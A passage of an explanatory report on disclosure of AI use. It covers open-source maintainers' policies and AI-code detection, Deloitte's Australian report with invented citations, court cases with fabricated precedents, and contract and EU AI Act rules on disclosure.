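The main argument for disclosure is that it helps maintainers decide how closely to check a contribution. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026), an earlier study of 118 policies, quotes the maintainers of ESLint, a tool that finds errors in JavaScript, who want declarations so that they can "perform appropriate reviews". A contributor who accepted an agent's output may not have thought about each line, as someone who wrote the code by hand probably would have.

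Suppose a maintainer receives 20 proposals, five of them made with AI. A close check takes an hour and a quick one takes 15 minutes. Checking everything closely would take 20 hours, but if all five authors declare their AI use, the maintainer can check only those five closely and finish in under nine hours. If three of the five don't declare it, their code gets only the quick check. This gives authors who use AI a reason not to declare it.

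As with scientific papers, AI use is only a rough guide to whether the author understands the work. This is an argument for the approach of the requests project, whose maintainers hold the contributor responsible for every line and do not want the tool named. ClickHouse's maintainers call AI "a normal developer's tool", like a keyboard.

Disclosure also helps with licensing problems, whether or not the author understands the code. Language models sometimes reproduce code from their training data almost word for word, and that code may carry a licence the project cannot accept. If a legal problem arises later, a label in the project's history lets maintainers find the AI-assisted parts. The rule at the requests project removes that label.

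Authors also have a reason to leave the label out, because a co-author line stays in the public record, where a future employer can find it. The experiment at the Chinese technology company showed that some reviewers rate authors lower for using AI.

Deno's maintainers try to reverse that incentive by promising "no penalty for using AI tools" but rejecting pull requests "if there is suspicion of undisclosed AI usage". This rule works well only if their suspicions are usually right.

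Suspicions of hidden AI use can be hard to settle, as a dispute at another project shows. The maintainer of an open-source media player closed a pull request as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 people endorsed the maintainer's comment. The pull request changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines, but none of its commits named an agent, and the contributor said they had used AI only for autocompletion. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the case in *Agent or Human?* and conclude that the evidence does not show who was right.

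### Counting AI use from the traces it leaves

Researchers can estimate how common coding agents are without asking anyone, because many agents leave traces. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million code repositories for four kinds of trace.

- Some agents commit under their own account.
- Some leave text in the commit message, such as a co-author line or "Generated by Replit".
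- Some add a tag to the developer's own name, as the tool Aider does with "(aider)".
- Some leave little except a configuration file with instructions for the agent, such as CLAUDE.md.

Searching for only one kind of trace misses most of the activity. In data up to October 2025, Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 commits with traces of Claude Code. Searching for its account alone would have found 28,154, or 3.3%. By contrast, another team's dataset contains 814,522 pull requests from OpenAI's Codex, but only 843 commits were traceable to it. Many projects combine all the commits in a pull request into one when they merge it, which can erase the agent's name.

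Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, looked for traces of coding agents in 128,018 established GitHub projects in February 2026 and estimated that 22% to 29% had adopted such agents. Their search included the lists of files that developers exclude from publication, since a developer who keeps CLAUDE.md private may still have to name it there.

All these counts are minimums for agent-written work, because traces are easy to lose or remove. Claude Code and Cursor both have settings that turn off or replace the co-author line, and Robbes and colleagues count any commit without a trace as human. Sometimes traces are missing even though nobody meant to hide anything. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) reports on a project to write a computer-checked proof, a rare case where the true figure is known. Language models made all 2,778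 commits, but only 28.4% name an agent. In the project's early days, agents working on people's computers committed under those people's accounts.

Changes in the number of traces can also mislead. Horikawa and colleagues note that Microsoft changed the default setting for naming Copilot as co-author in three consecutive releases of its code editor, so a rise or fall in Copilot's traces could come from a setting that most users never look at.

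A single trace is weaker evidence than the totals suggest. Anyone can type a co-author line, and a name that resembles a tool's may belong to a person, as *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) points out. A configuration file shows only that someone set up an agent. Khosravani and Mockus found signed Claude commits in 63.6% of the projects that had Claude configuration files. The other projects may have used Claude without signing its commits, or hardly used it at all.

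### Whether contributors follow the rules

Available evidence suggests that most contributors who use AI do not declare it. Li and colleagues studied eight widely used scientific Python projects whose pull request forms all ask about AI. In the typical project, 4.56% of pull requests from January to September 2026 contained a declaration. In 11 quantum computing projects, the typical share was 0.43%, but only three of those projects ask about AI.

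In a separate survey of people who work with quantum software, 715 of the 917 who answered a question about AI (78%) said they used it for quantum tasks. This figure isn't directly comparable with the share of pull requests that declare AI use, because it counts people and includes those who only used AI to read papers. But if those users relied on AI for one pull request in ten, and everyone declared it, about 8% of quantum pull requests would carry a declaration, nearly 20 times the share that do.

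The few declarations may also come from very few people. In one project, half of the commits in 2026 disclosed AI use, but a single maintainer wrote 1,107 of the project's 1,145 disclosing commits. Neither that project's disclosure rate nor the 4.56% shows how the typical contributor behaves.

When declarations are missing or vague, maintainers have to investigate. Li and colleagues also surveyed maintainers who took part in an annual event that pays newcomers small sums to fix problems in quantum software. Some had spent time working out how contributors had used AI, even when the code was acceptable. In 2026, five of ten said the event had created more work than they expected, compared with none of eight in 2023. The groups are tiny, but the complaint fits what curl and Node.js maintainers experienced.

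### Detecting AI in code

Code contains fewer clues to AI use than prose, because a programming language allows fewer ways to write the same thing. To test how well detection works without explicit mentions of an AI agent, Horikawa and colleagues collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 projects and removed every such mention. Given one agent commit and one human commit, their best detector scored the agent's as more likely to be AI-written 86% of the time.

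Signed agent commits made up only 5.9% of the recent total, so most flagged commits were human. At best, 33% of flagged commits were counted as agent commits. The true share may be somewhat higher, because some commits counted as human probably came from agents whose users had removed the signature. Even so, a maintainer who closed every flagged proposal would reject a lot of human work.

The detectors relied mostly on the length of the commit message and the size of the change. Claude Code's typical message was 73 words long, compared with 10 for human authors. A thorough explanation, once a sign of a careful contributor, now makes that contributor look more like a machine. Someone who wants to hide AI use can shorten the message.

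Detectors also fail on unfamiliar code. In *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life*, Djire (2026) tested two code detectors, DetectCodeGPT and GPTSniffer, on human and AI solutions to 18 programming problems. Both called almost everything AI-written, including the human solutions. Their accuracy was still 50% because half of each test set was AI-written.

Djire's experiment shows that a detector can do well in its developers' tests and fail elsewhere. It does not quite show, as Djire concludes, that detectors expire as models change, because it involved few problems and mostly older AI tools, including ChatGPT, whose code GPTSniffer was designed to recognise. Horikawa and colleagues provide better evidence of change over time. When they trained a detector on earlier months, its score for ranking Copilot's commits above human ones fell from 0.83 to 0.61 within ten months (0.5 is no better than chance),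 mainly because fewer of Copilot's commits contained a standard template. The score later recovered.

The risk of a false accusation depends on the programming language. In *From Tokens to Files*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran several versions of a new detector on 19,445 files from projects created before 2022, which they treated as human-written. One version wrongly flagged 0.55% of all files but 4.31% of those in Dart, a language used mainly for phone apps. That is 11 of 255 files, so the true rate for Dart could be from about 2% to 8%, still well above the average. Another version flagged no Dart files and did worst on Objective-C. A maintainer cannot assume that a detector's advertised error rate applies to the project's language.

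Detectors can also miss most files that contain only a little AI code. At a cutoff that wrongly flagged 1% of human files, none of the versions caught more than about 12% of the files in which AI had written less than a fifth of the lines. A detector can instead highlight suspicious lines, but on the older files it wrongly marked 17% of lines. A contributor whose human-written file had that many lines highlighted would have a hard time persuading a maintainer that no AI was used.

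### Closing, banning and shutting out strangers

Maintainers can rarely prove hidden AI use, so many punish poor work instead. Hora and colleagues counted 188 countermeasures in the 281 policies. Nearly half (91) were threats to close pull requests with little or no review, 39 were threats to ban or block users, and 26 were bans on agents that act without human supervision. These figures come from written rules, so they do not show how often maintainers carry out the threats.

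Maintainers can save time by quickly closing a poor proposal without establishing how its author made it. A ban is a weaker threat to someone with no reputation, because opening a new account is easy. The Ghostty terminal project goes further and puts people who submit bad AI work on a public list that other projects can use. That makes the penalty harsher, but one maintainer's mistake can then harm a contributor's standing in other projects.

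Other rules apply to all newcomers. Maintainers of mypy, a tool that checks Python code, close newcomers' pull requests if AI wrote most of the code with little human input. PocketBase, a small database program, is temporarily accepting pull requests only from existing collaborators. A project could also require a known member to vouch for each newcomer, but that would favour people who already have contacts.

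Suppose 100 newcomers send proposals, 20 of them careful, and each takes half an hour to read. Shutting out newcomers saves the maintainer 50 hours but loses all 20 careful proposals. The maintainer could instead ask newcomers to discuss their idea before writing any code. The maintainers of Docusaurus, a tool for building websites, require this for significant changes. If a five-minute exchange with each newcomer screened out 60 of the 80 careless proposals, the maintainer would spend about 28 hours and keep all the careful ones.

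That works only if newcomers write their own side of the discussion. This is probably why more policies forbid AI in comments and conversations (78) than in code (42). But a ban on AI in conversation is no easier to enforce than one on AI in code, and it is harder on people who write English as a second language. The maintainers of Directus, a content management system, let contributors use AI to draft, refine or translate their messages.

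Hora and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether such measures reduce poor contributions without driving away good ones. Newcomers who are driven away lose the chance to improve a program and, if they have no job or degree in programming, a way to show what they can do. Maintainers lose possible successors. Li and colleagues cite a survey in which 81.7% of public quantum software projects depended on a single contributor. Lone maintainers have the most reason to turn strangers away, but they also most need some of them to stay. At the annual event, organisers reported that checking unverified AI work had taken time away from mentoring.

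## Consultants' reports and court filings

A maintainer who doubts a stranger's code can at least run it, but clients who hire a consultant or a lawyer often cannot judge the work even after paying for it, because they lack the knowledge they are buying. Economists call such services credence goods. Car repairs are a common example, since a driver can tell that the car runs but not whether it needed the new part.

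Clients therefore judge the provider by the firm's name and its staff's credentials, and they assume that someone senior checks each report before it goes out. They cannot see those checks either. Paoli (2025) notes in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* that the UK's accounting regulator warned in June 2025 that the four largest firms were failing to monitor how AI affected the quality of their audits.

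Footnotes also reassure clients. A precise reference to a law journal used to suggest that somebody had read the article, so few clients looked it up. But a language model can write an equally precise reference to an article that does not exist.

### What Deloitte's client had agreed to

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, under which an IT system automatically penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. Deloitte was to check the system's code against the law and the department's policies.

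Deloitte described its use of AI in a letter of 2 September 2025, which the Department of Finance's *FOI 25-26/084* reproduces. It had proposed analysing the code with a tool based on ChatGPT, and had set out the risks and safeguards. DEWR assessed the proposal, agreed to it and ran the tool on its own cloud account.

Just before delivering the report, the team used chatbots without DEWR's approval to shorten a summary of a court case and to "complete and format" the citations from a list of sources. Staff reviewed the results and corrected some errors but missed others.

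The client knew about a substantive use of AI but not about a seemingly clerical one, which produced the known errors. Formatting a citation is as harmless as correcting grammar, but completing one means supplying facts, such as a title or a page number, that the model may not have.

### Who found the errors

DEWR's staff checked the report in the week before its completion on 4 July 2025. DEWR's *Documents Released Under FOI* includes their 12-item list of problems with the footnotes. Nine items concern broken links and three concern page numbers, and anyone can spot both kinds of problem without knowing the subject.

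Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, read the published report and found a book attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. He had never heard of the book, and its title lay outside Crawford's field. He told the Associated Press that the book was either an AI invention or "the world's best kept secret". The Australian Financial Review published the story on 22 August. Days later its reporter asked about a quotation from a federal judge, supposedly from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs.

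Deloitte's explanations changed as more errors came to light.

| Date in 2025 | What Deloitte said | What contradicted it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 August | The errors were only in the footnotes and reference list | The invented quotation was in the main text |
| 2 September | It had told DEWR the cause of the errors | DEWR replied that nobody had told it AI was the cause |
| 26 September | It had completed a full review and corrected the report | DEWR published further corrections in February 2026 |

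DEWR's reply is in a second set of letters, *Documents released under FOI*. The later corrections are on the page for its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). DEWR, the client, learned that AI had caused the errors only because a specialist outside both organisations happened to read the report. Most consultants' reports stay private, so outside specialists never read them.

### Whether the findings still stood

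Deloitte maintained throughout that the errors did not affect its findings or recommendations. That may be right, since much of the report relies on interviews and the department's own files, and a wrong reference to a legal scholar does not change what the code does.

One correction makes it harder to accept Deloitte's statement that the chatbot had worked from a full list of sources. The report had cited an article by Carolyn Adams on lessons from the social security system, but that article does not seem to exist. Deloitte replaced it with a real article by Adams about the office of the Australian Information Commissioner and added a second article by other people. This looks more like finding a source for a sentence already written than correcting a garbled title.

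Deloitte also judged its own work, in what it called an "Independent Review" directed by its chief risk officer. Accounting Times reported that a department spokesperson then confirmed the recommendations had not changed, but the unchanged recommendations show only that Deloitte stood by them.

The new version stated that Deloitte had used generative AI. According to RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), Rudge took this as a confession that AI had done "a core analytical task". But Deloitte's covering letter describes the addition as a record of the code analysis that DEWR had approved, and lists no added statement about the citations or the case summary. Readers who saw only the new report could easily have blamed the wrong tool.

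### The refund and what followed

DEWR asked Deloitte to repay the last instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the fee, because the payment depended on a report that met professional standards and because Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. Neither side cited a contract clause about AI in these letters.

Finance officials told senators they had learned of the errors from the media, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). Barbara Pocock, a Greens senator, wanted Deloitte to repay the whole fee.

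The firm's chief executive apologised on 14 October and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). The partner responsible was leaving by December, according to HRD's *Deloitte partner responsible for the AI debacle to leave the company*.

The Department of Finance also wrote to every federal agency that had hired Deloitte in the past year. The department asked Deloitte how the firm knew that similar errors did not "remain undetected elsewhere", according to *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025). At a Senate hearing in December, officials said they were reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

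In a similar case in Canada, Deloitte charged the province of Newfoundland and Labrador nearly C$1.6 million for a report that cited articles nobody could find. A retired professor named as a co-author of one of the articles said it was made up, according to Tech Newsday's *Ottawa stands by $1.1 million Deloitte contract despite firm’s AI citation errors*.

### Invented cases in court

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York case about an airline passenger's injury, two lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. When the airline's lawyers could not find the decisions, the judge asked for copies, and the two lawyers supplied text that ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000, mainly for standing by the fake decisions, and noted that using a reliable AI tool is not improper.

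In June 2025 the High Court in London dealt with a case in which 18 of the 45 decisions cited did not exist. The client had done the research with AI tools, and the solicitor had relied on it without checking. Lawyers are responsible for their filings regardless of who or what drafted them, and the court referred the solicitor to the profession's regulator.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material fabricated by AI. It held several hundred decisions by late 2025. Many involve people representing themselves, so the total includes more than lawyers' carelessness.

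Experience does not always help, because fluent text makes readers less watchful. HWL Ebsworth's *Rethinking contracts in the AI era* (2026) reports that the legal regulator in Victoria, Australia, calls this "plausibility bias" and warns that people new to an area of law may miss even gross errors.

### Declaring AI use or checking citations

Some courts, such as Canada's Federal Court, require parties to state at the start of a document if AI generated any of its content. The Federal Court says that this statement alone will not count against them. The High Court in London reminded lawyers that they must check their research against authoritative sources, but did not order them to declare AI use.

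In 2023, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, required lawyers to certify either that AI had drafted none of a filing or that a person would check whatever it had drafted. A US appeals court proposed a similar certificate for filings submitted to it but dropped it in 2024.

The Supreme Court of New South Wales requires witnesses to state that they did not use generative AI to write their affidavits, because an affidavit should contain the witness's own knowledge. Lawyers may use AI for written arguments if they confirm that every authority they cite exists, is accurate and is relevant.

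A court can enforce a rule that filers must check their citations much more easily than a rule that they must declare AI use, because anyone can look up a cited case and the opposing lawyers are paid to do so. As with ICLR's rule for papers, a duty to declare AI use mostly catches people who also failed to check their references.

### Why these cases cannot measure hidden use

An invented source exposes hidden AI use only if several things happen in turn, just as with the magazine articles that editors withdrew. The AI has to invent something, the author has to miss it, and a reader has to notice and speak up. The number of known cases is therefore roughly

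documents with hidden AI use × chance of an invention × chance the author misses it × chance a reader exposes it.

The number of exposed filings can stay the same while hidden AI use grows. Suppose lawyers draft 1,000 documents with hidden AI help, and a tenth contain an invented case. If lawyers miss half of those, and opponents or judges catch half of the ones lawyers miss, 25 are exposed. If lawyers instead drafted 5,000 such documents, but newer models invented a case in only 2% of them, the count would still be 25.

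The count can also rise while hidden use stays the same, because judges and reporters now look for invented cases. It can't be used to compare professions, because the opposing side has a reason to attack a court filing, while a consultant's report usually goes to a client who hopes it is right.

The known cases also provide little evidence about the most consequential hidden use, which is having AI write the recommendations. If a consultant does this and then checks every footnote, readers won't find false citations that reveal it. A client might find the advice bland or badly suited to its business, but people gave bland advice before 2022 too, so this wouldn't prove that AI wrote it.

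### Contract terms and professional guidance

Australia's government published model contract clauses on AI on 17 March 2025, almost three months after it hired Deloitte (AGS's *Legal update no. 327*). The clauses cover both sellers who may use AI to provide a service and sellers who build AI systems. The law firm Mallesons writes in *The DTA's model AI clauses* that sellers must get written approval before they use an AI system. It adds that sellers may already be using AI without the agency's knowledge if their contracts do not prevent it. It also warns agencies not to copy the clauses without considering how they will work in practice.

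Another law firm, Sparke Helmore, advises contract managers to assume that every contractor uses AI or soon will (*It's time to treat almost every procurement as a procurement of AI*). Outside organisations that use AI in delivering DEWR's services must now follow its *Third-Party AI Assessment Framework*. Canada's federal employment department, which had its own C$1.1 million contract with Deloitte, said that all its contracts set conditions on AI.

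Such a clause probably would not have prevented the Australian errors. Deloitte's team had asked for approval for the code analysis, and the firm's own policy already required it to tell the client. The team probably did not think to ask about citations. A clause would have helped afterwards, because DEWR could have claimed a breach of contract without arguing about quality.

The government can also punish suppliers under its general code of conduct by cancelling a contract or excluding them from new ones. But its twice-yearly statement to the Senate on breaches by consultants covers only contracts of A$2 million or more, according to the Department of Finance's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026), so a contract the size of Deloitte's would not appear in it.

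Professional bodies have mostly avoided a general duty to disclose. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) tells lawyers to answer truthfully if a client asks about AI. They must also raise it themselves in some situations, such as before entering the client's confidential information into a tool, or when its output will influence a significant decision in the case. They would not normally have to mention drafting a routine letter with AI unless asked. This duty is narrower than the rules at most scientific journals, which ask for a declaration even when AI has only helped with the writing.

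### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Under Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, an organisation that publishes AI-generated or AI-altered text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI was involved. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026.

It exempts text from disclosure if a person has reviewed it or it has gone through editorial control, and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Most reports from professional firms would probably qualify, since somebody reads them and the firm or its client puts its name on them.

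If the Australian report had appeared in the EU under this rule, Deloitte could have pointed out that its staff had reviewed the AI's output. That review missed the invented book, so the dispute would have been about how thorough a review has to be. The duty does not cover reports that stay with a private client, because they are not published to inform the public.

### Liability instead of disclosure

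The exemption assumes that readers do not need to know about AI use if someone is responsible for the text. Clients already accept this for human help. A law firm does not usually label the paragraphs a trainee drafted, and the partner who signs is responsible for all of them. The maintainers of the requests project take the same view of code. Relying on liability instead of disclosure also spares firms that are honest about AI and careful with it from the disclosure penalty.

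A firm has a financial reason to check its work only if it expects errors to cost more than checking. Suppose a draft contains invented references, and checking every citation would cost A$10,000. If the only penalty were a refund of A$97,587, checking would save money only if the chance of discovery was above about 10%. Deloitte lost far more than the refund, including a partner and some of its reputation, but only because the report was public and the story spread worldwide. A firm whose reports stay in a client's files faces less risk.

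An approved scheme also limits Deloitte's liability in Australia, according to the firm's letterhead. In its 2026 terms for UK government buyers, Deloitte's British firm promises to work with "reasonable skill and care" (Deloitte, 2026). Under such a promise, a client usually has to show carelessness as well as a bad result. Carelessness is easy to show when a report cites an invented book, but harder to show when a model wrote a mediocre recommendation.

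Even identifying the legal entity responsible can be difficult. In May 2026 the accountants' professional body in Newfoundland and Labrador said it could not investigate the province's report because the contract was with Deloitte Inc., not Deloitte LLP (Canadian Accountant).

Compensation may also go to the wrong people, since clients act on advice long before anyone finds its errors, and others may be harmed in the meantime. DEWR got its refund, but if a flawed review had left a fault in the system, the jobseekers who lost payments would have borne the cost.

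Liability is a good substitute for disclosure when errors are easy to find and the person who signed is easy to punish, as with citations in court. When the client cannot recognise an error, liability is a poor substitute, and the client has reason to know about AI use in advance. The same is true when the client is paying by the hour or choosing a firm for its experts' own judgement.

A general statement that a firm "may use AI" does not help much, because it is true of nearly every firm. DEWR had a more detailed statement about the code, but it did not lead anyone to check the footnotes. DEWR needed to know that a chatbot had completed the citations. The report had at least 141 footnotes, and an official spending five minutes on each could have looked up every source in about 12 hours.
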